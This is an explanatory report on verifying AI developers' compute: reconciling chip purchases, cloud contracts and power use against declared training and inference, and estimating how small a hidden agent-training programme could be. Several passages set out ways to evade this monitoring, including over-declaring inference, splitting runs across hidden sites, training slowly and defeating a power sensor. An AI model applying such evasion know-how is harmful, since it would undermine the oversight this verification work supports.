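# Reconciling AI chip purchases, energy use and cloud contracts with declared AI workloads

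## What it means to reconcile a developer's compute

Reconciling an AI developer's compute means comparing the computing power the developer could have used over some period with the work it says it did, and asking about whatever is left over. Auditors check a warehouse in a similar way, by subtracting sales from the stock that came in and counting what remains on the shelves. For an AI developer, the stock is time on specialised chips. Much of the evidence for it is commercial, because a company that wants a lot of computing power has to buy chips, pay for electricity, sign contracts with cloud companies (which rent out their computers) and report some of this to investors.

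The developer declares what it ran, and a verifier tries to work out whether the declarations are true and complete. The verifier may be a regulator, a hired auditor, a treaty body or another state.

### Chips, hours and operations

An *accelerator*, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Large developers run several kinds, so auditors convert the mixture into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. A *chip-hour* is one accelerator used or reserved for one hour, and cloud companies usually bill in this unit. A developer's *fleet* is all the accelerators it can use, owned or rented.

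Chip-hours measure time. The unit of work is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and people state the size of a training run as a total of these. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25. What connects time to work is *utilisation*, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the operations the model itself requires. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum a cloud company would do for each customer:

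compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation complicates the reconciliation because it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the engineering quality, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A verifier who knows only that a chip was busy for an hour could therefore be wrong about how much work it did by a factor of ninety. This is a good reason to do the accounting in chip-hours and convert the developer's declared FLOP into them, one of three methods the paper describes for comparing declared work with supply.

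Three kinds of work use most of the chip-hours. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Each attempt is called a *rollout*, and when the tasks are long and require many steps of independent action, the process is called agent training. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce output, for customers or inside the company. At the chip level, a rollout is also inference, which makes it hard to sort chip-hours by purpose.

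### The balance

With everything in chip-hours, the calculation itself is a subtraction:

residual = supply − declared training and research − declared inference − accepted slack

Supply is the size of the fleet multiplied by the hours in the period. Slack covers time a developer loses for legitimate reasons. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) say idle capacity includes spare machines that operators keep running in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that have not yet started work.

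A small percentage of a large fleet's compute can still be a large quantity. In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 H100e for a 30-day month, which supplies 72 million chip-hours. It declares 40 million for training and research and 22 million for inference, and the verifier accepts 6 million of slack. The remaining 4 million chip-hours are under 6% of the total, but they equal the output of about 5,600 H100s running continuously for the month. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the remaining hours provide nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the size of the 2024 training runs that Wasil and colleagues had in mind.

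A positive residual is only a reason to ask questions, because every term in the subtraction is an estimate, and a miscounted shipment or sloppy bookkeeping can produce the same gap as a secret project. A developer can also hide work while showing a residual of zero, by declaring inference it never ran and using those chip-hours for something else.

### Why anyone would draw it up

A law might let developers build tools and narrow systems, such as models that translate text or predict protein shapes, but forbid them to train autonomous agents. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for a good purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a bad purpose, and that the two differ at most in code and data. An inspector who finds the data center therefore learns very little about whether the developer is complying. Testing the developer's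 public products could also miss a violation, because the developer may never sell the forbidden system.

The remaining approach is elimination, which Shavit describes as showing that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which other runs did. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if permitted work accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few are left for a violation. This argument also requires an estimate of how many chip-hours a violation would take and a way to check that the permitted work happened.

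A developer can evade a pause on training, or a cap on research compute, by using machines that nobody counts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development short of switching the chips off has this weakness, including some that never mention compute. For example, to enforce a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally, an auditor has to know that the model isn't already running on a cluster the auditor can't see. Lifland reports only medium confidence in the overall case, but this step seems to hold for any rule that a company has a motive to break. Enforcing such rules therefore seems to require compute accounting, though that alone may not be enough.

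In an open letter of 28 July 2026, quoted in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The same post quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that his company can't simply slow down because an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries is very hard to get. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which parties miss out on deals they would all like because none can tell whether the others are complying.

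### Known and unknown data centres

A developer could hide work in a known data centre or in a secret one. Baker and colleagues set two separate goals for a verifier. The first is to confirm that the developer has accounted for the use of its known data centres. The second is to confirm that it has no secret data centres and no large, scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

The division grew out of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, asks whether a state's declarations are *correct* and whether they are *complete*. A declaration can be correct in every line and still leave out a site. Both goals above concern completeness. An AI developer's declaration is correct if the developer did the training and inference it lists. Baker and colleagues also ask whether honestly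 declared work obeys the rules, which the IAEA's two questions don't quite cover.

In a compute balance, correctness and completeness are hard to check separately, because a developer could exaggerate its declared workloads to account for compute used on undeclared ones. Some rules don't require checking both. Baker and colleagues note that if a treaty only limits how much compute a country may own, the verifier can ignore how the compute is used and look only for undeclared clusters. Under a ban on agent training, the verifier would still have to check how compute is used.

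How much undeclared compute the balance can reveal depends on how the verifier estimates supply. Counting the chips in declared buildings covers only those buildings, whereas an estimate from shipments, invoices and capital spending includes every chip the developer paid for, wherever it went. Chips missing from the declared buildings then show up as unexplained chip-hours, although this estimate still misses chips that somebody else bought on the developer's behalf. Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to spot, and better distributed training methods will let many modest data centres work together as one.

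Technical proposals often cover only known sites. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared workloads match. The paper uses the same scheme of goals and puts undeclared compute outside its scope. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but Baker and colleagues observe that a rational violator goes wherever detection is least likely, so a system of checks is about as good as its worst one. A violator might also combine some unexplained hours in a declared cluster with some in a hidden one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that would matter in total.

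### What the verifier can see

The quality of a balance depends on the verifier's level of access. With only public information, such as company accounts, announcements, planning documents and satellite pictures, a verifier can roughly estimate supply but has little evidence to check the developer's account of how it used the chips. Compelled commercial records, such as invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills, improve the supply estimate considerably and allow a partial check of declared inference, because customers pay for it. Only the developer's internal logs and meters provide direct evidence of which job ran on which chip and how much of the fleet was actually idle.

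Cloud companies hold some of the most useful records at the middle level. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that they add up each customer's compute, check the total against the accelerator-hours billed, and report it twice a year to accredited auditors or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls. It also calls for cloud companies to share information, since a customer can avoid notice by splitting work among several of them.

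Wasil and colleagues instead group verification methods by whose permission the verifier needs. They separate methods that a state can use on its own, such as energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, from inspections that need the other side's consent and from methods that depend on special hardware. Their first group does not correspond to any one of the levels used here, because a government can order a domestic company to hand over its invoices but would have to get a rival state's by other means. Harack and colleagues think such one-sided methods are of limited use for learning what computations a rival runs. They still value these methods because outside knowledge of a state's chips and power supply restricts how much it can leave out of its declarations.

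### Why count chips and not something else

Building an AI system also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, and a verifier could in principle try to account for any of these. Baker and colleagues compare them by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Specificity matters because verifying the use of a general-purpose resource means looking into a lot of unrelated activity. Algorithms are fairly specific but take up almost no space. Training data also takes up almost no space and is less specific. Researchers are somewhat easier to find, but they don't spend all their time on one project, and others can learn what they know. Electricity has a large physical footprint but many other uses. High-end AI chips do well on both criteria because they are specialised products, are housed by the thousand in large buildings and draw a lot of power.

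The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be copied, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. The board lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

This advantage holds only above a certain scale. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so policing projects that small would mean monitoring gamers. They limit their framework to the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They also expect monitoring to get harder as chips improve and better algorithms get more out of each one, and they doubt that monitoring compute can prevent a given capability indefinitely.

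### From bookkeeping to verification

The idea began closer to management than to arms control. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, called for compute accounting standards, arguing that companies had no equivalent for compute of the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles they use for money. Large firms had each built their own internal tracking systems, so totals from different firms, and sometimes from different divisions of one firm, were not comparable. CSET wanted standards mainly to help companies manage their budgets and to support oversight, and it wanted standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to take on the work.

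Meanwhile, people worried about catastrophic risk were thinking about the chips themselves. Cullen (2022), in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, described a register that would show regulators who held each numbered chip at all times, and looked for precedents in the control of fissile material. Shavit proposed checking how chips were used as well as tracking them. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, the developer would keep a transcript of every training run to explain the snapshots, and governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could amass chips and then declare too few. Inspectors could then establish a run's total compute or the fraction of its steps that used reinforcement learning. The second measure is close to what inspectors would need to enforce a rule against agent training.

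Earlier writers used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much compute a customer consumed. By the time of the 2025 verification reports, the meaning had changed. Baker and colleagues use the term for comparing the sources of compute with its uses, the balance described above. The older problem of standards remained. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned that laws were already attaching duties to compute thresholds without making clear how to count compute, and that developers could exploit the ambiguity.

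More recent work has started to develop tools for reconciliation. Dean and Larsen specify a database in which a company would log all of its GPU-hours by type of work, as the basis for regular compute allocation disclosures. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU with a sensor outside the chip and compared it with recordings of declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which forbidden training alternated with declared inference, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 such monitors would raise more than a thousand false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that an operator who runs training while the verifier is making the reference recordings can prevent the monitor from detecting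 training, without setting off any alarm. This kind of sensor also works only on chips that the verifier has already found.

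## How much compute hidden agent training would need

A compute balance almost always leaves some compute unaccounted for, so a verifier has to decide how large a residual matters before measuring it. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any gap as noise, or a suspicious verifier can treat it as proof of wrongdoing. The detection target is the smallest programme worth catching, expressed in chip-hours and as a share of the developer's fleet. This target also determines how accurate the measurements have to be. An estimate of supply that could be wrong by 10% is not much use for finding a programme that takes 3%.

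If a rule allows tools and narrow systems but bans autonomous agents, the amount of hidden compute that reconciliation must be able to detect depends on how much compute agent training needs. This is harder to estimate than the compute needed for pretraining, partly because developers publish less about agent training and partly because the same number of operations takes more chip time than in pretraining.

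### How agent training uses chips

Agent training starts from a model that has finished pretraining. The developer's software gives the model a task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests, and an environment to work in. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software executes any commands in the text and feeds the results back to the model, and this repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. Each such attempt is called a rollout. The software collects several rollouts of each task because the learning signal comes from comparing them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) used eight rollouts of up to 30 steps for each task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, which means up to 240 rounds of generation per task before any learning happens.

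Next the software scores the rollouts, either with a mechanical check, such as whether the tests pass, or by running another model as a judge. It then runs the rollouts back through the model, calculates parameter changes that make the better attempts more likely, and applies them. The cycle starts again with new rollouts. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where the data stay fixed. In reinforcement learning every update changes the model, so the developer has to keep generating new attempts.

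Generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves, because a chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory for each token and spends much of its time waiting for them. During the update, it can process all the tokens of a rollout together, which keeps its arithmetic units much busier. Uneven rollout lengths cause further delays. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes chips that finish their rollouts early and sit idle until the longest one in the batch is done, because the update can't start without it.

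In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters (the ones that take part in computing each token) on 10 trillion tokens of rollouts. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, and updating the model on it takes 6. Generation therefore needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the updates need 6 × 10^24. If the chips reach 10% utilisation during generation and 40% during the updates, generation takes 5.6 million H100-hours and the updates take 4.2 million. Generation thus accounts for a quarter of the operations but 57% of the chip time.

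Measured shares for generation vary a lot around that 57%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens take 70% of computational resources. At the same length, *History Rhymes* reports that generation takes 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, rising to over 95% when the limit is 32,000 tokens or more. The ALFWorld runs also spent about 95% of their time on sampling. Both *SortedRL* and *History Rhymes* present methods for speeding up rollouts, so their settings may have been chosen because rollouts are slow in them. In small question-answering runs in *TRACE* (2026), by contrast, the update took 66.5% of the time for one model and 75.4% for a larger one. But the tasks that would worry a verifier are long, and for those the invented example probably understates generation's share of the time.

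The example also leaves out two things that can increase the chip-hours needed. Long contexts require extra computation to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, and the stored intermediate results fill up memory, so each chip can handle fewer rollouts at once. Slow environments can also add chip-hours, because a chip may sit idle while a test suite runs or a web page loads, and that time still counts as use.

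Overall utilisation may therefore be much lower than the example assumes. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. The invented example averages about 23% over its two phases, above both ranges. At 5%, the same training would take 44 million H100-hours instead of 10 million. A verifier who set the target in FLOP and converted it to chip time at pretraining efficiency would underestimate how much chip time hidden agent training uses.

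### Published budgets

Most of the detailed budgets for reinforcement learning come from research papers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run on a model with 8 billion parameters. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents, used about 61,000 H100-hours. Generating its tasks and environments took another 3,500 H100-hours and about $2,800 of access to other companies' models. The model access was a tiny expense, but a verifier who checked only the developer's own chips would miss it.

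Task generation may take a larger share of compute at the companies that build leading models. DeepSeek's model report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), attributes essentially all the gains from later training stages to better synthetic tasks and environments rather than to new algorithms.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, is one of the few open accounts of how much compute later training uses relative to pretraining. Training cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour, or about 1.4 million H100-hours. Pretraining used most of those hours, even though each later stage was run several times to find good settings. Everything after pretraining took about nine days.

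That used to be the normal pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in everything afterwards (post-training). Then, around September 2024, new techniques made it worthwhile to use far more compute in post-training. Epoch AI mentions one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon be as large as the whole training budget, so Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year.

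For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the base model. The range is wide mostly because nobody outside the company knows the real figure. The same analysis estimated that GPT-4.5, a model trained mainly by pretraining, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, or 86 to 396 million H100-hours. The 100,000-hour reinforcement learning run is about a thousandth of the lower figure. Research runs of that size help show how agent training behaves, but they are weak evidence of how much compute it takes at a leading company in 2026.

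### One frontier run compared with a fleet

Anthropic's internal measurements are a better guide to training compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published them in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had tended to overestimate the compute and that many of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

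For comparison, take a fleet of 1.74 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, derived from the company's power capacity by a method set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 40% utilisation, such a fleet does about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 0.5% of that, and the whole fleet could finish it in under two days. (It could get through all 400,000 hours of the reinforcement learning study in a quarter of an hour.)

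The run looks just as small when measured by cost. At $2 an hour, its roughly 69 million H100-hours would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's bill for a single quarter, the third of 2026, was almost $10 billion for computing and the infrastructure around it, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

The 0.5% estimate assumes 40% utilisation, which is a pretraining figure. If all 10^26 operations went into agent training at an average utilisation of 10%, the run would take 278 million H100-hours, or 1.8% of the fleet's year. Real models combine pretraining and agent training in proportions that few companies disclose, so 0.5% is best read as the low end for a run of this size.

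The accounting period also matters. A developer that wanted the hidden model within 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, just under 2% of the fleet. Spread over a year, the same work needs fewer than 8,000, and the gap in any one month is only 0.5%. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could publish their compute allocation every two weeks. This would make a concentrated run easier to spot than annual reporting would, but it wouldn't help much against a developer willing to train more slowly.

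### Adding the experiments

Before the final run that produces a released model, a company's researchers usually test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending goes to final runs. They used figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They took the models each company released over roughly the same period, shifted one quarter later because the spending comes before the release, and converted the estimated FLOP of the final runs into dollars. They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

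Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, so the small share going to final runs doesn't seem to depend much on how much a company spends in total.

Dividing the 0.5% by these shares gives a whole programme's share of the fleet's annual compute. For a final run of 10^26 FLOP, research and training would together use about 2% at MiniMax's ratio, a little under 4% at Z.ai's and just under 5% at OpenAI's. A verifier should therefore expect a complete secret programme behind a model of this class to use roughly 2–5% of such a fleet's annual compute.

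Denain and Wu note that their shares measure spending, not operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. This suits a balance in chip-hours, since a company that rents chips pays by the hour however much arithmetic they do. The estimates have more serious weaknesses. They cover only three companies, all with wide error bars, and the OpenAI estimate predates the large increase in reinforcement learning. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4–23.5%). Applied to the same run, that interval would give a programme of about 2–7% of the fleet.

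The division also assigns the secret model an average share of research, although it may need more or less than the company's other models.

Even 5% is a demanding target. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could keep the error in a company's disclosure to about 6% when the company is under strong pressure to cheat. In their example disclosure, 7% of compute is idle and 64% goes to research on making models more capable. A programme using 2–5% of the fleet would fit inside the idle compute, or could be disguised as 3–8% of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest halving each threshold in case the developer splits the work between declared and secret sites, which would lower the target for the declared fleet to 1–2.5%.

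### What could make the programme smaller or larger

A developer that can copy others needs fewer experiments. It may learn from publications which methods work, or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. This would fit MiniMax's higher share of final runs, but Z.ai also trails the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's, so they consider the evidence inconclusive. A developer that already knew exactly what to do would need only the final run, and the programme would shrink towards 0.5%.

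Reusing a declared model could lower the figure much further. If the rule lets developers pretrain general language models for use in tools, a developer could declare that work honestly, copy the model, and hide only the agent training. Kaplan's figures suggest how much that last stage can add to a model's capabilities. The successive Claude models 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 with almost the same loss.

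If the base model took 10^26 FLOP and the hidden stage took 30% of that, the top of Epoch AI's assumed range for early reasoning models, the hidden stage would need about 83 million H100-hours at 10% utilisation. Because rollouts are so inefficient, this is again about 0.5% of the fleet's year. At the bottom of the range, 1%, the hidden stage would need under 3 million hours, or 0.02%. The invented training run from earlier in this section would need 0.06%, which is less than six hours of work for the whole fleet. A subtraction with errors of several percent could not detect either of these two smaller programmes.

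Failed runs would add to the compute a secret team needs. The team can't easily ask colleagues why a run has gone wrong, and Epoch AI argues that scaling up this kind of training takes a lot of testing, particularly on large, new models. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents that had to train other models launched 5,391 GPU jobs, of which 73% finished. The rest failed, were preempted by other jobs or were cancelled. The share of hours spent on unfinished jobs may be quite different. In the agentic scaling study, failed runs, calibration and pilots accounted for only about 1,000 of the 48,000 hours in the original experiments, but the study measured how known methods scale, which is much less likely to go wrong than building something new.

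How much compute an agent needs also depends on its skill. One agent in *RSI Arena* used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred the model it trained to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000. Across all ten agents, using more compute didn't correlate with better ratings. A verifier therefore can't assume that a capable hidden model required a compute-heavy search, or that such a search would have produced a capable model.

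The reductions seem more worrying than the increases, because a clumsy programme is larger and easier to find, whereas a competent developer with a good declared base model might use well under 2%. The 2–5% target is reasonable for a programme that builds a model from scratch, but for agent training on top of an existing model, the verifier would need evidence from the developer's own logs.

### Falling training costs

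Some readers took Kaplan's figures as bad news for compute monitoring. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that most proposed international agreements rely on it. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that any cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be enough, or soon will be. Another commenter drew the milder conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A modelled, so a pause could not last as long.

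The problem gets worse over time if the rule forbids a fixed capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued, and applied to experiments as well as final runs, a programme that takes 2–5% of the fleet today would need only about 0.3–0.8% of today's fleet a year later, and a smaller share of the fleet if it had grown by then.

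Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less pessimistic. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also asked how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a covert project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These are guesses, and such guesses can be far off, as the disclosure had just shown. Nesov had put some of the Opus models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and responded to the disclosure by halving the estimated computing power behind them, from 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000.

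Another reason to doubt that small projects will benefit fully from progress at the frontier is that some improvements may do little at small scale and become valuable only in large runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's made-up example, a design that makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP yields only a 10% gain at 10^20. Davidson is writing about the speed of AI progress, not verification, but the same effect would make a sixfold yearly gain too optimistic for a covert team with a few hundred chips. It would limit runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP less, because they are large enough for many of these improvements to work.

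机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limits on the pace of its research. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If that is right, falling compute requirements weaken rules on the size of a single run more than rules on a company's total research compute.

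Legal thresholds for single runs were meant as a rough filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using them to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and updating them or adding other measures as the technology changed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold works when developers report honestly, but it is much harder to use as a detection target, because the fleet in the example could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about four hours. Outside the fleet, the run would need only about 800 H100s for a year, fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues designed their framework to catch.

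Another response is to change what the verifier has to measure. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips run only inference from permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Under an inference-only rule, any training is a violation, so nobody has to work out how much compute a dangerous run needs. Lui warns against relying on inference-only verification alone, and notes that verifying training is technically harder but would let some training continue. A rule that permits training tools but forbids training agents would require this harder verification, because the verifier has to allow a lot of training and still detect a forbidden run that may use less than 1% of the chips.

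## Counting the chips a developer controls

A hidden programme that took 2–5% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's would use 35,000–87,000 H100e, and any error in the supply estimate changes the residual by the same amount. A sales-based count starts with the chip makers, because there are few of them, and follows the chips through each later sale to the company that uses them.

### From the chip maker to the developer

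TSMC makes the chips, which are designed by companies such as Nvidia. Nvidia often sells them to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and a server may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a cloud company or a developer. Each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET pointed out when he described this chain to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, but it also creates records.

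| Link in the chain | Main records | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Revenue by segment; units, prices and serial numbers | Everyone sees the revenue; the rest takes cooperation or legal compulsion |
| Server builder, distributor, reseller | Orders, invoices, shipping papers, server serial numbers | The firms involved, and authorities with power over them |
| Border | Customs declarations, export licences | Government agencies; the public sees totals by product code |
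| Cloud company or other owner | Asset registers, installation dates, rental contracts | The owner and its auditors |
| Developer | Cloud bills, job logs | The developer, and in part its cloud company |

Customs data are the most useful public record of where chips go after the first sale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. But customs codes describe types of goods, and no code neatly covers AI equipment, so Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to decide which ten-digit US codes cover products for building and running AI infrastructure.

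The declarations may also be false. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) reported on servers declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country. Malaysia had introduced permits for shipments of US AI chips the year before, but a permit system doesn't catch chips that are declared as something else.

A verifier can sometimes detect chip smuggling by comparing two countries' trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such records rarely match exactly, since countries may value goods differently or disagree about where a shipment in transit came from. A sixfold difference is harder to explain by these causes, though the totals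 don't show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

### Turning Nvidia's revenue into chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts from the computing part, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It removes 1–5% for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives told investors, and then divides by price:

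chips of one model = computing revenue × hardware share × that model's share ÷ average price

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the most common version, which gives roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips. It counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's sales come to between 650,000 and 830,000 H100e. The uncertainty about price alone is about 180,000 H100e, twice the size of the largest hidden programme in the 2–5% range.

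Chip prices are uncertain partly because some reports give the price of a bare chip and others divide the price of a complete server by the number of chips in it. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server cost about 38% more than the chips inside it. Nvidia sells both bare chips and complete servers, and nobody outside the company knows the exact mix.

Figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only about 2% too low because the overcount of Hoppers offsets most of the undercount of Blackwells. The gap is larger in computing power because Blackwells are faster. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the model falls about 850,000 H100e short of Huang's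 figures, which is half of OpenAI's fleet. Huang's numbers are round, so the true error could be somewhat smaller or larger.

The supply of parts provides another check on estimates of chip volumes. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make them and compares the results with the world's supply. This is a good way to catch an estimate that is far too high, since the supply of parts limits how many chips can be sold, but it is less useful for determining who bought them.

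### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so the chips have no market price and often there is no sale to the final owner. Google's TPUs are, however, sold one step earlier, when Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC.

Broadcom reported about $20 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year, and its executives said custom accelerators made up about 65% of that, or about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to Google. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

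The estimated price is about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for a v7. Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips, so the count depends heavily on which model Broadcom was making in each quarter. Epoch AI got much of that information from conversations with experts. The v7 is also much faster, so the error in H100e should be smaller than the error in units.

Indirect estimates of chip counts can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite data on two large campuses and guesses about what share of the chips they held. A few weeks later, Amazon told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction in March. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, the estimate was too high by more than 700,000 H100e, which is more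 than xAI's whole fleet.

Even the correct figure is ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and Amazon published the number five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests these two problems could add an error of about 10%.

### Chips sold and chips running

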